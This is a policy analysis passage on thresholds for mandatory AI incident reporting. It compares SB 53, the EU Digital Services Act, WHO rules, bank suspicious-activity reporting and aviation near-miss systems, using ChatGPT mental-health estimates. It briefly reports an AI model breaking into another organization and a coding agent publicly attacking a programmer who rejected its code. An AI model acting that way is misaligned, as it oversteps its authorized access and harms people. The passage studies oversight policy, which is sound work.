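GovAI also recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It wants independent investigations of the most serious events, clearer rules on which data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. Better tracing might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner who had attacked it.

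*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California:

- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- strengthen the organizations and methods it relies on to evaluate AI;
- prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

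It also treats how to sort incident reports by urgency as one of the state's most important early decisions. According to the report, governments risk adopting bad rules if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait. SB 53 was supposed to ease this problem by giving them better evidence about AI risks. The law served that purpose poorly in July, because its reporting rule did not require OpenAI to tell the state anything about the break-in.

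In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, Newsom had already told state officials to recommend ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. On November 18, officials published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order a model's emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

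On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He planned to issue another executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing. The legislature had not passed any of the bills, and SB 53 still used the definition of a critical safety incident that had excluded the break-in.

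## Small percentages of very large user bases

Some harms connected with AI affect a tiny share of a chatbot's users every week and have no clear beginning, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, which was a single event with a specific victim and date. The best-documented of these harms is mental distress among ChatGPT users.

### OpenAI's estimates

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

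- about 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent;
- about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the warning signs, reviewed them with outside experts, and used a detection system to flag real conversations that matched them. One person can appear in more than one category. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved.

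Because the signs are so rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the users flagged. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but its announcement did not give the detector's error rates. Suppose that 500 of every million users are in such an emergency, and the detector catches 400 of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. It then flags about 700 users in a million, or 0.07%, but about three in seven of those are false alarms, and it misses 100 real cases.

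The figures also do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would use any product this popular, and some of these conversations may have helped them.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that 560,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. The number of users has since grown by half. OpenAI put it at 900 million in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and at more than a billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). By December it was above 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting.

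The shares from October 2025 appear to be the latest. OpenAI's updates in February and May 2026 described new safeguards but didn't give new estimates of how common the signs were. The table therefore applies the old shares to the new totals, and the true numbers could be higher or lower.

| Date | Weekly users | Psychosis or mania (0.07%) | Suicidal planning (0.15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
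| February 2026 | 900 million | 630,000 | 1.35 million |
| September 2026 | 1 billion | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 840,000 | 1.8 million |

### A threshold never met and a threshold always met

Under a relative threshold of 5% of users, OpenAI would have to report only once 60 million people were affected in a week, or 120 million if the threshold were 10%. To reach the 5% threshold, signs of suicidal planning would have to become 33 times as common, and signs of psychosis or mania 71 times as common. Even if no user fell into more than one category, all three categories together would come to 0.37% of users, or about 4.4 million people.

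Small percentages can make a problem look minor in other settings too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that fewer than 2% of teenage users stayed on ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026, a Chinese news report based on Reuters). If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2% would be 200,000.

A fixed threshold of 100,000 people, the number in DORA's client test for banks, would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is more than eight times that number, and its estimate for suicidal planning is 18 times it, so the company would have to report every week. A rule that applied the lower of the fixed and relative thresholds would not help, because the fixed one would be lower.

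A regulator would learn something important about scale from the first weekly report, but very little from the next 51 that year. OpenAI would still send one report a week if a faulty update doubled the number of people in distress, or if the number halved. The regulator could ask for the exact count each time and track changes, but then the threshold would serve no purpose.

Officials could not follow up the individual cases either. OpenAI itself seems to struggle with this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

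A fixed count can also miss a small service that is much more dangerous per user. Suppose a companion chatbot has 5 million weekly users and 1% of them show signs of psychosis or mania. That rate is about 14 times ChatGPT's, but the company would not have to report because only 50,000 people are affected.

Deaths connected with many separate conversations would not be counted together under SB 53's test for catastrophic harm, which requires a single incident. According to OpenAI, however, a court has combined a number of mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

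### The Arcadia Impact stress test

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, designed their framework to decide which AI incidents need an international response. It has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it?
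4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident that meets the third criterion gets the highest outcome, "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt. Any other incident must reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on the severity scale and spread across borders to be escalated. Lesser incidents that reveal a wider risk lead to an "alert", and the assessor discards the rest.

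The ten incidents came out as follows:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualized deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted pro-Kremlin disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
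| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

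The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well for harms that were individually small. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour, but a single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. Psychological harm was also difficult to assess this way. It is usually impossible to tell whether one chatbot conversation was decisive in a person's illness, so an assessor who examines conversations separately may never find that AI was a cause.

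Grouping related cases under the fourth criterion gave the researchers something large enough to assess. OpenAI has had a similar problem with individual users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside an earlier conversation. For rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now keeps short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs.

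Grouping does not solve the problem of what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions": low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear start or end. Psychological harm from chatbots affects people in many countries all the time, so it always meets the criteria on cross-border harm. If meeting those criteria triggers the framework, the trigger is always active, and if it does not, the framework misses the harm altogether.

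The ten results are weaker evidence than the totals suggest. The researchers tested their own framework by walking through each incident, asking whether it would have triggered a response, at which step and on what evidence, and then varying the details. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group of people. Ten chosen cases also cannot show what proportion of real incidents a law would miss.

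Two of the five escalations do not follow clearly from the framework's rules. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any, and the framework has no method for combining categories. On a strict reading, both should have been alerts, which would leave three escalations and four alerts instead of five and two, with the three discards unchanged. The paper also treats OpenAI's 0.07% figure as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately, so it probably understates how many people were affected.

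Another weakness is that the researchers discarded the school shooting case because AI had not helped cause the attack. If the allegation is true, a developer had a credible warning and kept it from the authorities, which reporting laws are supposed to prevent.

### Watching for changes in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm from standing conditions. A developer would measure how common a harm normally is, keep measuring, and report when the rate moved too far from normal.

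The idea comes from finance. Financial firms compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to set "impact tolerances", which define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Monitoring tolerances takes preparation. Under Basel II, an international set of banking rules, banks could do it only after they had agreed on categories of events and reported them consistently.

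AI developers have not reached that stage. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for "disempowerment potential". It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That category only partly overlaps with OpenAI's, so nobody can use the two sets of figures to compare the companies. Gomez and colleagues would first standardize the categories, then replace occasional studies with continuous monitoring, and only then set thresholds.

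Under a relative threshold, a developer reports when the current rate reaches a set percentage above its baseline. If the baseline is 0.07% and the set percentage is 20%, the threshold is 0.084%. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 1,008,000 people.

Suppose a faulty update makes the model more likely to encourage users' delusions, and the rate rises to 0.09%. The table compares three rules:

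| Rule | Normal week: 840,000 people | After the update: 1,080,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of users | No report | No report |
| 100,000 people | Report | Report |
| 20% above the baseline | No report | Report |

Only the last rule distinguishes between the two weeks. It would also work for the small companion chatbot if someone set the chatbot's baseline by comparing it with other services instead of accepting its usual 1%.

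However, a tolerance expressed as a percentage is a relative threshold, and it favors large services. If ChatGPT's rate rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, another 120,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI would not have to report the increase. A service with 10 million users and a rate of 0.09% would have to report an increase of 2,000 people.

Using the lower of two thresholds could correct this. The developer would report when the rate was 20% above the baseline or when the number of people was 50,000 above the number expected from the baseline, whichever came first. The fixed number would set the lower threshold for services with more than about 357 million users. For ChatGPT, it would reduce the threshold from 0.084% to about 0.074%.

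Detecting such a small change takes a lot of data. If OpenAI checked a random sample of one million users, it would expect to flag about 700, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 26. An increase of 50,000 people across the whole service would add only 42 to the sample, too few to confidently distinguish from chance. In a sample of ten million, the increase would be about 417 and chance would typically move the count by about 84, so the change would stand out clearly.

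### Who sets the baseline?

The developer has the conversations, so it will probably produce the first baseline. It also has a reason to prefer a high baseline, which leaves more room before it has to report. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and continuous monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines, each in a different way.

Records from ChatGPT's early years may not provide much of a baseline for the 0.07%. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at one stage looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The 0.07% may therefore already include an increase that nobody measured.

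A developer can also change the reported rate by changing its detector. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 400 real cases and 300 false ones in every million users. If engineers make it stricter and it flags 350 real cases and 100 false ones, the reported rate falls from 0.07% to 0.045%, although just as many people are in distress. The new detector may well be better, but the change could hide a real increase in the same month. A regulator could require developers to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while and publish both results.

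Frequent updates to the baseline create another gap. If the rate rises by 15% every quarter and the developer resets the baseline each time, no measured increase exceeds a 20% tolerance. After two years, however, the rate has tripled, from 0.07% to about 0.21%. Keeping one baseline for several years would catch this, and so would a separate limit on the total increase.

The harder objection is that a baseline can make the existing level of harm seem acceptable. Even if 840,000 people a week is already too many, a rule triggered only by changes in the rate will not produce a report while the rate is stable. Such a rule also misses increases in harm that come from a growing user base. Between October 2025 and December 2026, the estimated number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week rose by 280,000 with no change in the assumed rate. The Bank of England's approach is more useful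 here than the fraud example because it sets a limit on what is tolerable, regardless of what is normal. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and a public authority has a better claim to do so than the company that profits from the service.

Outsiders also need to test the detectors. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI replied that linking can take hours and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, countered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. The system that alerts parents may differ from the one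 that produced the 2025 estimates, so the tests do not prove that the estimates are too low, but they suggest that a regulator should check a developer's detectors before relying on them.

### The Digital Services Act

An existing EU law, the Digital Services Act, could bring in some of that checking. It puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the EU's population. Although this number corresponds to a percentage of the population, it is an absolute threshold because it does not rise with the size of the company, and it brings large services under those duties.

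On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

The Commission relied on OpenAI's own count, which was 159.1 million users according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has since reported a higher figure in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to September 30, 2026, which is more than four times the threshold.

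ChatGPT passed the threshold long before the Commission designated it. OpenAI declared 120.4 million users in October 2025, but Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still described designation as hypothetical, because it was unclear whether ChatGPT was the right kind of service. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission eventually decided ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine, partly because it can search the web.

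The same classification could limit what the law covers. OpenAI's figures include only people who use ChatGPT's search features, but someone in distress may talk to the chatbot without using search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is still unclear whether the new duties cover the chat function. They see a case for including it as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks along with those of search. A precedent for excluding it is Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service.

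If the chat function is covered, the law works fairly well for standing conditions. A company must assess a continuing risk even if no incident has crossed a threshold. Independent auditors must examine its compliance, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. The researchers could use that data to check a baseline or a change of detector. But none of the duties that Vermeulen and Lemoine list requires a company to report a sudden increase in harm within days, so regulators could learn of a faulty update long after it had reached users.

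The law's strictest tier also leaves out services with few users. A companion chatbot with 5 million EU users stays below the threshold no matter what share of them is in distress, and a model that a developer uses only internally has no public users to count.

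## The same events tested under each kind of rule

Real reporting laws differ in many details besides their thresholds. To isolate the thresholds, this comparison applies five simplified rules to two invented developers with equally capable models. The small developer has $100 million in revenue and 500,000 users. The large one has $400 billion in revenue and one billion users.

The rules require a developer to report:

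- under a relative rule, damage of at least 5% of its revenue or harm to at least 10% of its users;
- under a lower-of rule, damage of at least $500,000 or 5% of revenue, or harm to at least 100,000 users or 10% of them, using the lower figure in each pair;
- under a catastrophe rule, at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths;
- under a limited catastrophe rule, the same events, but only if its revenue exceeds $500 million;
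- under a precursor list, any theft of model weights, any break-in by its model at another organization, and any finding that a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability, even if only its own staff use the model.

The limited catastrophe rule is hypothetical, because California applies its $500 million test to safety plans and other duties, not to incident reports.

The first two rules produce these thresholds:

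| Threshold | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rule, damage | $5 million | $20 billion |
| Relative rule, users | 50,000 | 100 million |
| Lower-of rule, damage | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Lower-of rule, users | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Damage to anyone counts, but only once someone has measured it. Nobody dies in the five events below, and the victim of the break-in spends $300,000 on investigation and repairs. The table shows which developer would have to report each event.

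| Event | Relative | Lower-of | Catastrophe | Limited catastrophe | Precursor list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no known harm | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Model breaks into another company, no injuries | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both |
| $200 million in damage | Small only | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Harm to 0.05% of users | Neither | Large only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
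| Dangerous capability in an internal model | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both |

### Why the results differ between the developers

Damage of $200 million is twice the small developer's annual revenue and 40 times its relative threshold, but only 0.05% of the large developer's revenue. Under the relative rule, any developer with revenue above $4 billion could leave this event unreported. Under the lower-of rule, both developers would have to report it because $200 million is far above $500,000.

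An event that harms 0.05% of users harms 250 people at the small developer and 500,000 at the large one. Neither developer has to report it under the relative rule, because 0.05% is far below the 10% threshold. Under the lower-of rule, the large developer must report it because 500,000 exceeds the fixed threshold of 100,000. The risk to each user is the same at both companies, but the large developer has harmed 2,000 times as many people.

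The revenue limit on the catastrophe rule makes no difference in the table, because none of the five events is large enough to trigger the rule even without the limit. If an event caused $1.5 billion in damage, the large developer would have to report it, but the small one would not, even if its model were equally capable.

Some of these results would change under different assumptions. If the break-in had cost the victim $600,000, both developers would have to report it under the lower-of rule. If the law counted the value of stolen weights as damage, and the weights were worth $2 billion, the relative rule would require the small developer, but not the large one, to report the theft.

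The precursor list would produce reports in six of the ten cases, the lower-of rule in three, the relative rule in one and the catastrophe rules in none. This count favors the list, since three of the five events are on it by design. The list does not cover the damage or the harm to users unless a listed event caused them. Together, the list and the lower-of rule would cover every case except the small developer's 250 harmed users.

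### Diseases that countries must always report

The World Health Organization (WHO) already uses a precursor list for disease outbreaks. Its International Health Regulations, which are binding on countries, divide events into three groups. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which includes amendments that WHO's members adopted in June 2024.

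| Event | The country's duty |
|---|---|
| A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza | Notify WHO |
| An event involving certain other diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever or Ebola | Assess the event, and notify WHO if it meets the test |
| Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause | Assess the event, and notify WHO if it meets the test |

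To assess an event, officials consider whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

A country's size does not affect its duty to report the diseases in the first group. An island with 10,000 people and a country with more than a billion must both report a single case of smallpox. The duty also doesn't depend on how many people have died, because WHO needs to hear about the case while there is still time to stop its spread. These cases are rare enough that the duty produces few reports.

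A list can omit a new danger. COVID-19 first appeared as a cluster of pneumonia cases with an unknown cause, so it was not on the list of diseases that countries must always report. The third group covers such events, and the 2024 amendments mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. A list for AI would need a similar open category, though developers would then have to judge which unlisted events were serious enough to report.

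The comparison with AI is closest for stolen weights, because a developer can often tell whether someone has copied them. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities. WHO publishes case definitions for its listed diseases, and a laboratory can confirm smallpox, but there is no equally well-established test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The main objection to low thresholds is that they flood regulators with reports. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) gives a mathematical model of how this can happen when banks report suspected money laundering.

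American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of a crime such as money laundering. Regulators deliberately leave "suspicious" vague, because criminals could avoid a precise rule. The model has four steps:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring a transaction. Monitoring may reveal a warning sign, but the sign is not always right.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
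3. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report, not everything it knows, and decide how much effort to put into investigating.
4. If they prove that an unreported transaction was money laundering, they fine the bank. They never fine it for an unnecessary report.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering. The warning sign appears in 80 of those and in 180 of the 900 legal ones. If a bank reports only the transactions with the warning sign, it files 260 reports, and 31% of them involve laundering. Of the 740 transactions it doesn't report, 2.7% involve laundering.

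Suppose also that the authorities investigate each transaction with a probability equal to the chance that it is laundering. They carry out about 100 investigations and catch about 25 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions instead, the authorities can't tell from the reports which ones are suspicious. They still carry out about 100 investigations, but catch only 10 launderers.

A bank reports a transaction without a warning sign when

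q × I × F > c,

where q is the chance that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the authorities discover this, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. Here q and I are both 2.7%, so the bank has about a 1 in 1,369 chance of a fine. If a report costs $100, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds $136,900. But if monitoring costs $50 per transaction, a fine below about $35,000 is too small to make selective reporting worthwhile. The fine therefore has to be between these two figures.

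Takáts suggests lower fines, a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines, or a fee for each report. The fee would discourage unnecessary reports, which make the others less useful.

The model fits some of the American evidence. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so this doesn't prove that excessive reporting caused the decline.

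Evidence from Italy is less favorable to the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure from a regulator can therefore produce more useful information, though inspections differ from large fines.

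### How many reports American banks file

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The annual totals come from the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports. About 335,000 institutions and other filers submit these or related reports.

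Most reports probably never contribute to a case, but investigators use FinCEN's database of them heavily. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened began with a report from the database, usually a suspicious activity report. In the FBI's program for complex financial crime, 38.8% of active investigations had links to suspicious activity or cash transaction reports. A link doesn't show that the report helped, since investigators might have found the same evidence elsewhere.

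Subjects of investigations in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4% of the year's total. That is a small share, but other agencies also use the reports.

### Would AI developers flood a regulator?

A few developers could still file many reports. In fiscal 2024, ten filers submitted about 45% of all suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). That is an average of more than 200,000 each.

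Those filers produce so many reports because they watch huge numbers of customers. A law requiring AI developers to report every suspicious user could have the same result. If the large developer flagged 0.01% of its one billion users each week, it would file 5.2 million reports a year, more than all American financial institutions combined. It would also face the incentives in Takáts's model if "suspicious" were vague and the law punished only missed reports.

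The precursor list instead covers events at the developer or caused by its models. Even if ten developers each reported an alarming 1,000 such events a year, that would be fewer reports than American financial institutions file in a day.

Developers also have different incentives from banks. Vague rules can lead banks to report too much, but banks report on their customers. A developer would be reporting its own failures, so it would be more likely to file too few reports than too many. Car manufacturers reported too little when American safety regulators gave them unclear instructions about which documents on defects to hand over. According to Wei and Heim, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

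Takáts also treats fixed reporting rules, such as the $10,000 threshold for cash, as a separate and simpler problem, because the authorities can check later whether a bank followed them. A duty to report stolen weights is closer to this kind of rule. But people can arrange their behavior to avoid fixed rules, as money launderers do when they split a large deposit into several smaller ones.

In the example, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would report everything once the fine exceeded $13,690. But the fine would have to be at least $24,300 to make monitoring and selective reporting worthwhile, so no fine would lead the bank to do both. This problem may become more relevant to AI, because AI developers can automate their paperwork more easily than most companies. A regulator could limit the number of reports by requiring a named employee to review each one, or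 by charging a fee.

The regulator also needs enough staff to act on the reports it receives. In its paper on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum recommends building this capacity at the same time as the reporting duty. This is good advice, but it justifies hiring specialists rather than excluding stolen weights from the list.

### Who decides that a threshold has been met?

A precise list still leaves room for judgment. A developer might argue that an intruder only viewed a file containing weights, or that a test result fell just short of a dangerous capability. A developer could also avoid finding a capability by not testing for it, so a rule that requires developers to report findings must also require them to test.

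WHO separates notifying it of an event from deciding that the event is an emergency. A country must notify WHO of events that *may* be an international emergency. WHO's Director-General then consults the country and an expert committee before deciding whether there is one. The country can disagree but cannot veto the decision.

WHO may also hear about an outbreak from someone other than the affected country, in which case it must offer to help that country assess the danger. If the country refuses and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. It generally keeps countries' own notifications confidential until it declares an emergency, unless those countries agree otherwise or certain other conditions apply.

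An AI law could use the same division. A developer would report any event that might be on the list, and an agency with technical staff would decide whether it was. Under California's deception clause, by contrast, the developer must first judge whether a model's behavior demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lower standard for the first report would produce some false alarms, but developers would find it harder to justify not reporting. The agency would also need to accept information from victims and employees, because a developer may miss an event or hide it.

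Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities to government agencies, independent experts and other participating developers. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details of how they build their models. A developer that contributed nothing would receive nothing from the others, which would give it a reason to take part.

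### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, when its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

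The near miss killed nobody and caused no damage, so neither catastrophe rule would have required a report. A report to other airlines might have prevented the crash.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such events. It recognized that pilots might not trust an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. So it asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the system. The FAA pays for it.

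Pilots who report an incident to NASA can also avoid punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
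- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA then removes identifying details and destroys the original. NASA says that nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued over 8,150 safety alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Officials can therefore manage a large number of reports if they have specialists to sort them. The system's effect on flight safety is harder to measure because, as NASA acknowledges, nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

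GovAI suggests testing safe harbors for AI companies. These could follow this model, with no fines for accidental events that a developer reports promptly. Takáts recommends a fine-free period to discourage banks from reporting too much, whereas the FAA's waiver encourages pilots to report events they might otherwise hide. AI developers have incentives closer to those of pilots, because they would also be reporting their own mistakes.

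Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name can hide them among many thousands of others, but a detailed report about a frontier model could reveal which of perhaps ten companies built it. A voluntary system may still work well for minor failures that several developers share. Wei and Heim found that systems designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Governments might therefore need a confidential channel for near misses and a separate compulsory one for events such as stolen weights, where officials must know which company to contact.
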